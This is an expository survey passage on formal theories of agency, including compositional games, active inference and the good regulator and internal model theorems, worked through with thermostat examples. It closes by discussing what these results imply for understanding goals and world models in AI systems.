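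Mathematically, emergence means that the comparison map between the combined behaviour of the parts and the behaviour of the whole has no inverse. In a December 2022 talk, Capucci listed this kind of lax behaviour among the features shared by many existing theories of systems.

Whether something counts as emergent depends on what we record about the parts. Given the arena and the two selection functions, the Nash product correctly predicts that Ana and Ben betray each other. The 2021 slides give a similar formula for games played in sequence, where two strategies form an equilibrium of the whole if each is an equilibrium of its own game when the other game counts as part of its surroundings. Predicting the whole this way requires knowing how each part behaves in all possible surroundings, so watching Ana and Ben separately, each in one situation, would not be enough.

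This work is now dormant, like Capucci's work on how agency composes. Capucci planned to develop tools for studying these failures using ideas from cohomology, which measures obstacles to fitting local pieces together. Capucci also wanted to correct the simple calculation to account for these failures.

### Agents made of agents

Hedges uses "emergence" in a similar sense for active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Karl Friston and others developed. According to the theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. If a prediction fails, the agent can revise its model or act until the prediction comes true. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, explains to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that the theory treats goals as predictions that the agent cannot revise. A person whose brain always predicts a normal body temperature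 will put on a jacket before going out in the cold. In these terms, a thermostat predicts 20 degrees and switches on the boiler to make the prediction true.

In a post for the CyberCat Institute (2024) on joint work with Toby Smithe, Hedges begins with passive inference. Here the agent has a fixed model of how hidden causes produce observations, and only has to reason back from the observations to the causes. Let the model be a process φ followed by a process ψ, and let φ†_π be the reversal of φ by Bayes' rule, given prior beliefs π. Then

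(φ ; ψ)†_π = ψ†_(π;φ) ; φ†_π

where the semicolon means "followed by". To reverse the whole, one reverses ψ and then φ, just as backpropagation works back through the layers of a network. Passive inference is therefore compositional.

Hedges and Smithe conjecture that this fails when the agent also has to learn the model. The combined system might then never reach true beliefs, even if the environment stays the same. Hedges hopes that the resulting behaviour could account for intelligence and creativity, since "there aren't many other places that they could be hiding". This is speculation based on a conjecture, and Hedges admits that nobody yet knows how the combined system behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, one can calculate that combining the agents leaves both worse off.

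Other researchers use active inference to say when a group is itself an agent. *As One and Many* (2024) proposes that a collective of active inference agents can form a larger agent, with its own predictive model, if it maintains a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. The Nash product provides no such test, since it combines any set of players, whether or not they interact.

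Kulveit doubts that any existing theory handles the relation between a group and its members well. Game theory works for agents on one level, such as people dealing with people or firms with firms. Kulveit wants a theory that treats a firm as the same type of agent as its employees, so that the same construction works at the next level up. The theory should also describe influence from the top down, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. A cult is a harder case because its members approve of what they are doing, so their goals match the cult's, but they seem to have lost some of their agency to it.

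Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, works only upwards, from individuals to the group, and usually produces something that isn't an agent, such as a contract. In a market, traders and prices affect each other, but Kulveit finds these interactions too limited. Kulveit sees the same problem in AI alignment, where a system that receives fifteen conflicting desires will combine them somehow, and people may not like the result.

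Each theory covers something that the others leave out. Capucci's games show which combinations of choices survive a conflict of goals, and how those combinations change when a decision passes from one player to another. Hedges's version of active inference describes what an agent infers about hidden causes, which the games above do not represent. Kulveit has a question and no finished formalism, but the cult example involves agents changing what other agents want. The Nash product cannot describe this because it takes every player's selection function as given.

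*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) comes closer to describing influence from above. One kind of agent, a manager, outputs a wiring pattern, so it can change how lower-level agents connect to their surroundings. It can also pass formally stated goals to the agents that carry them out. Smithe presents this as work in progress.

A remark in Capucci's diegetic paper suggests another approach. In that paper, a player's selection function may depend on their current strategy, so the strategy can encode preferences, such as risk aversion, as well as a plan of action. A modeller could then describe a firm whose payoff rises as its employees' preferences shift towards loyalty. Capucci makes the remark about games of incomplete information, where players may not know one another's preferences, and does not apply it to firms or cults.

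## When can a system be said to have beliefs about its environment?

A player in one of Capucci's games receives a payoff table, so the modeller never has to ask what the player believes about its situation. Real controllers get much less information. A thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature in one corner of one room and has no list of what each setting would lead to. If it still keeps the flat warm, must it contain some model of the flat?

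In their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued for the claim in the title, which people still rely on. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports that some even use it to argue that machines are conscious, on the grounds that good regulation requires an internal model and that an internal model is enough for some kind of experience. The 2026 paper rejects the second premise but accepts the first, which is also doubtful.

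### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setup, a system takes a random state, a regulator sees the state and acts, and together the state and action determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, which measures how spread out the outcomes are. Suppose the weather is frosty, mild or hot, and the regulator of a flat can heat, do nothing or cool. If the matching action always brings the flat to 20 degrees, a regulator that always picks it achieves zero entropy.

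The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each kind of weather. Suppose that in frosty weather the regulator sometimes acts so as to reach 20 degrees and sometimes so as to reach 23. One of these temperatures is at least as common overall as the other, and always aiming for that one would make the outcomes less spread out. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, and they call this function a "model".

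*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" of any maths paper Wentworth has seen. The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, since one that makes some random choices with no effect on the outcome regulates just as well. The regulator also sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. It counts as a model if its action is a function of that state, even if the function ignores its input. If a flat is so well insulated that doing nothing always gives 20 degrees, a regulator that always does nothing counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a heater that holds the flat at 35 degrees all year scores perfectly. Wentworth treats that measure as a choice more than a mistake, and switches to maximising expected utility.

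Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. Suppose a night caretaker leaves a note for the day caretaker, who then receives the day's instructions. Suppose also that any difference in the night caretaker's estimate of the boiler's condition would change the best response to some possible instruction. Then the shortest note that always allows the best response must record the whole estimate, including its probabilities. That record is a model in the usual sense, but the argument assumes that the regulator always responds optimally and uses as little memory as possible. Wentworth was unsure whether a related result, for regulators with imperfect knowledge, also held for entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version that holds for entropy.

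### A theorem for every good regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what it means to have one. Capucci is one of the paper's four authors. It appeared in the proceedings of an artificial life conference in October 2025. Researchers in that field have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which gave the four a reason to doubt the original claim.

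Their agent has a set X of internal states, a function r : X → A that picks an action, and a function u : X × S → X that updates the state when a sensor reading arrives. This is a lens, with r as the forward pass and u as the backward pass. The environment has its own set of states Y and a function e : Y × A → Y × S, which takes an action and returns a new state and a reading. Coupled together, they change as follows at each step:

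(x, y) ↦ (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x))

An invented example is a thermostat with two states, "heat" and "rest". At each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is in heat and cools by one degree if it is in rest. The sensor then reports "low" if the room is at 19 degrees or below, which puts the thermostat into heat, or "high" if it is at 20 or above, which puts the thermostat into rest.

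The observer now chooses a good set G, made up of acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state. G can restrict the environment, as for a thermostat, or the agent, as for an animal that regulates its own body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the observer can find a regulating set R that is non-empty, lies inside G, and is forward-closed, which means that a pair in R always leads to another pair in R. If the thermostat should keep the room between 18 and 21 degrees, one regulating set is

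R = {(heat, 18), (heat, 19), (rest, 20), (rest, 21)}

From (heat, 18), the pair moves to (heat, 19), then to (rest, 20), then back to (heat, 19). From (rest, 21), it moves to (rest, 20). A pair that starts at any of these four values therefore stays among them.

The observer can also credit the agent with beliefs, using a map ψ that assigns to each agent state the set of environment states the agent supposedly considers possible. Not every map will do. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is somewhere in a set B, takes action a, and receives reading s. That person can work out where the environment could be now:

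update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

The map ψ is consistent if, for every state x and reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The new belief must include every possibility the agent could not rule out. It may include others, so the agent can forget information, but the agent can't exclude a possibility without grounds.

R gives the beliefs ψ(heat) = {18, 19} and ψ(rest) = {20, 21}. A person who knew that the room was at 18 or 19 and switched on the heating would expect 19 or 20 next. A reading of "low" leaves only 19. The thermostat then stays in heat, where its attributed belief is {18, 19}, which is less precise but still includes 19. A reading of "high" leaves only 20, and the thermostat moves to rest, where its attributed belief is {20, 21}. The same check succeeds when the thermostat starts in rest.

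The goal gets a map of its own, φ, which assigns to each agent state the environment states that would satisfy G. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if ψ is consistent, ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. In other words, the agent always believes that its goal is satisfied, and its beliefs hold together. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it is a subjective good regulator under the maps obtained from R and G. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

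1. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty.
2. R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).
3. R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. Forward-closed means that if y is in ψ(x), the next environment state is in the belief attached to the next agent state. Take all the y in ψ(x) that would produce a given reading s. Their successors are exactly update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so both conditions require the same thing.

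### Doorstops and detectives

The paper's example of a trivial model is a doorstop. It has one state, performs one action (existing) and receives one reading. Suppose that an open door stays open while the doorstop is there. Then R contains just the open door, and by the theorem an observer can credit the doorstop with the belief that the door is open. At the next step it "updates" to the same belief. The surrounding building and the set R could be far more complicated, but the belief would still never change, because the doorstop has no second state to attach another belief to.

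Virgo and colleagues argue that the artificial life agents that seem to have no model do have one in this new sense, though it may be trivial in some cases. For the same reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that an engineer might as well begin by building a model, since someone designing a doorstop, for example, doesn't need to start that way.

At the other extreme, they place a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs attributed to the detective would follow what the detective actually knows. They suggest that the difference is how far the agent and its environment are "intertwined", and that many systems fall between the two extremes. They do not define a measure of this, and the theorem applies to the doorstop and the detective in the same way.

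### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own version of Conant and Ashby's claim. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) states informally that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. A heating system that precisely cancels out the nightly drop in temperature, for example, would need some part that repeats every 24 hours. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this is the same kind of model that cognitive scientists mean when they describe the brain as a Bayesian reasoner.

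They define the engineers' kind first. For systems that take no inputs, M models X if there is a function μ from the states of X onto all the states of M such that

μ(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(μ(x))

where upd is the rule that moves each system forward one step. Running X and then simplifying must give the same answer as simplifying and then running M. Let X be the hour of the week, with 168 states, and let M be a boiler timer with 24. The function μ forgets the day, and the equation holds because 6 a.m. is followed by 7 a.m. on every day of the week. The definition also admits trivial cases. The timer models the combination of itself and an unconnected fridge, although it carries no information about the fridge.

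The principle assumes an environment that nothing else affects, a plant, and a controller that observes the plant's full state. From any starting point, the full system must eventually reach the target states and stay there, and from then on the controller must run without responding to the plant, like the timer. Baltieri and colleagues prove from these assumptions that the controller models the full system, including itself. The classical conclusion, that it models the environment, also requires that each environment state occurring on target goes with exactly one combined state of the plant and controller. They find this last assumption hard to motivate. Assuming that the controller runs without feedback is also strong, since a controller that faces random disturbances has to keep reacting to stay within its margin.

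*The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the classical theorem and leaves its bearing on agent-like structure to a later post. When a reader objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, its author replied, "That sounds about right", and added that Wonham and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold naturally for real controllers doing their job. The objection is easy to see in the 2025 version. The controller is part of the full system, so the full system's state always determines the controller's. The only thing left to prove is that the controller's next state depends only on its current one, which is already assumed in the condition that the controller runs without feedback.

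### Filtering with possibilities

Bayesian filtering is a method for keeping track of something hidden while it changes. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that the boiler in the basement works, and a working boiler has a 10 per cent chance of breaking overnight. By morning your estimate should fall to 72 per cent. You then find the radiator cold. A working boiler leaves it cold a quarter of the time and a broken one always does, so the weights are 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18 for a working boiler and 0.28 × 1 = 0.28 for a broken one. The new probability that the boiler works is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 39 per cent.

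Possibilistic filtering keeps only a list of what could be true. If the list starts with "working" and "broken", a cold radiator leaves both on it, while a warm one removes "broken". The update rule in the embodied-agent theorem is this kind of filtering.

Baltieri and colleagues turn an engineer's model into a filter by treating the set of all states of X that μ sends to a state m of M as the belief associated with m. When the timer shows 6 a.m., its belief is the set of seven 6 a.m.s in the week. An hour later, its belief is the set of seven 7 a.m.s. They prove that, for systems without inputs, every model gives a consistent interpretation as possibilistic filtering in this way.

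The timer is an unusual reasoner because it never uses an observation. To keep this consistent, the paper attributes to it an imprecise model of the week, in which 6 a.m. on Monday could lead to 7 a.m. on any day, so observations would not change its conclusion. Its beliefs also never overlap, because each hour of the week belongs to one time of day. Bayesian filtering in general has neither restriction, so the paper treats it as the broader notion of a model. The later theorem for embodied agents uses this freedom and drops the requirement that the controller see the whole plant.

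### How much the observer decides

The same thermostat, in the same room and with the same goal, can have three different sets of beliefs. The smaller set {(heat, 19), (rest, 20)} is also forward-closed, and it gives a thermostat that is always certain of the temperature. The largest regulating set inside G gives the overlapping beliefs {18, 19, 20} and {19, 20, 21}. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and hold that asking which interpretation is correct is either meaningless or a question about something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. The observer also chooses the boundary of the agent, much as the modeller does in the 2021 framework. Still, the dynamics rule out some interpretations. For example, an interpretation in which the thermostat believes "21" when heating and "20" when resting fails the consistency test, because heating a room from 21 degrees gives 22.

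The theorem assumes a goal, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a utility function from an agent's preferences. Their result, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents as a classical account of agency, shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the theorem, Virgo and colleagues say, the observer imposes the good set. An observer can therefore make any system a good regulator, even a stone that rolls into a ditch and stays there, by starting it anywhere, recording every state it passes through, and calling those states good.

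The theorem also predicts little. The paper describes the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise", so an observer who knows R and the rules of both machines learns nothing more by attributing beliefs. The attribution is useful in practice only because the beliefs are true as long as the pair stays in R, so anyone who sees that the thermostat is heating can infer that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees. But finding R requires knowing how the room behaves.

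Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both older principles define an internal model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one. According to Thobani, a genuine model makes predictions that represent features of its target in a form the agent can use. The thermostat fails this test because nothing inside it uses ψ. Virgo and colleagues would have little reason to disagree, because they describe their subject as "as-if" agency. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that the good regulator claim, applied to living things, can be read as a useful description of behaviour or as a claim about internal organisation that needs evidence. The new theorem supports only the reading about behaviour.

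The paper suggests three ways to reduce the observer's role but does not carry them out. The first is to study every division into agent and environment, every goal and every regulating set at once, a task to which category theory seems suited. The second is to score interpretations numerically and prefer the better ones. The third is to take a privileged goal from biology and let the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists.

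### What this means for AI systems

The theorem belongs to a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts that this is enough for AI safety. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Shah notes that the usual argument for AI risk uses agency as an explanation: a deployed system will do something new and dangerous because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, we still need to explain why it does. The comment predates the 2025 theorem but applies fully to it, because the theorem assumes successful regulation and redescribes it.

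Another group of results draws stronger conclusions from an agent's abilities by making stronger assumptions about them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes work in which Richens and colleagues show that an agent that does well enough on a rich family of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how its environment changes. One can recover this model by querying the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) explains that such proofs are needed because the classical results show only that an optimal controller can use beliefs, not that it must.

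These results are more useful for finding out what a trained network takes to be true, because they give a procedure for extracting an answer. They require an agent that can do many things, unlike a doorstop, which has to do only one. Virgo and colleagues suggest that their own theory could provide groundwork for extracting models of this kind, but they give no method. Biehl is pursuing the general theme in "Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI", one of fifteen small projects that ARIA lists in *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

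### Towards a general principle

The goals Capucci lists on the homepage include an abstract account of good regulators and a modern, "model-free" internal model principle. The homepage does not explain "model-free". In reinforcement learning, the term describes a learner with no explicit model of its environment, which would make the phrase a deliberate paradox. It could also mean that the principle does not depend on any one way of modelling systems. This second reading fits Capucci's description, also on the homepage, of double categorical systems theory as a way to discuss systems and behaviours without committing to a particular kind of model.

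On either reading, the 2025 papers are only a start. Both work with plain sets and functions in discrete time. Baltieri and colleagues expect much of their account to carry over to smooth and random systems, but Virgo and colleagues warn that it is not obvious how to extend the embodied-agent theorem to random systems. Virgo and colleagues' work began partly as an attempt to simplify the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, but they do not know whether the two are related in any precise way.

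There seems to be no sequel by all four authors. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), from outside the group, applies the embodied-agent theorem to observers inside a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. The closest follow-up, Baltieri and Virgo's *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026), concerns the belief updates themselves. Computer scientists have long known how to replace a machine whose next state is uncertain with a predictable one, by tracking the whole set of states it might be in. The standard probabilistic version averages over these states and ignores what the machine has output along the way. Baltieri and Virgo show that when each intermediate output is taken into account, the same general construction produces Bayesian filtering exactly, without anything added specifically for belief updating, and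 that this works for machines that involve chance. Their result describes an ideal reasoner watching a machine and does not establish what a successful regulator must contain.
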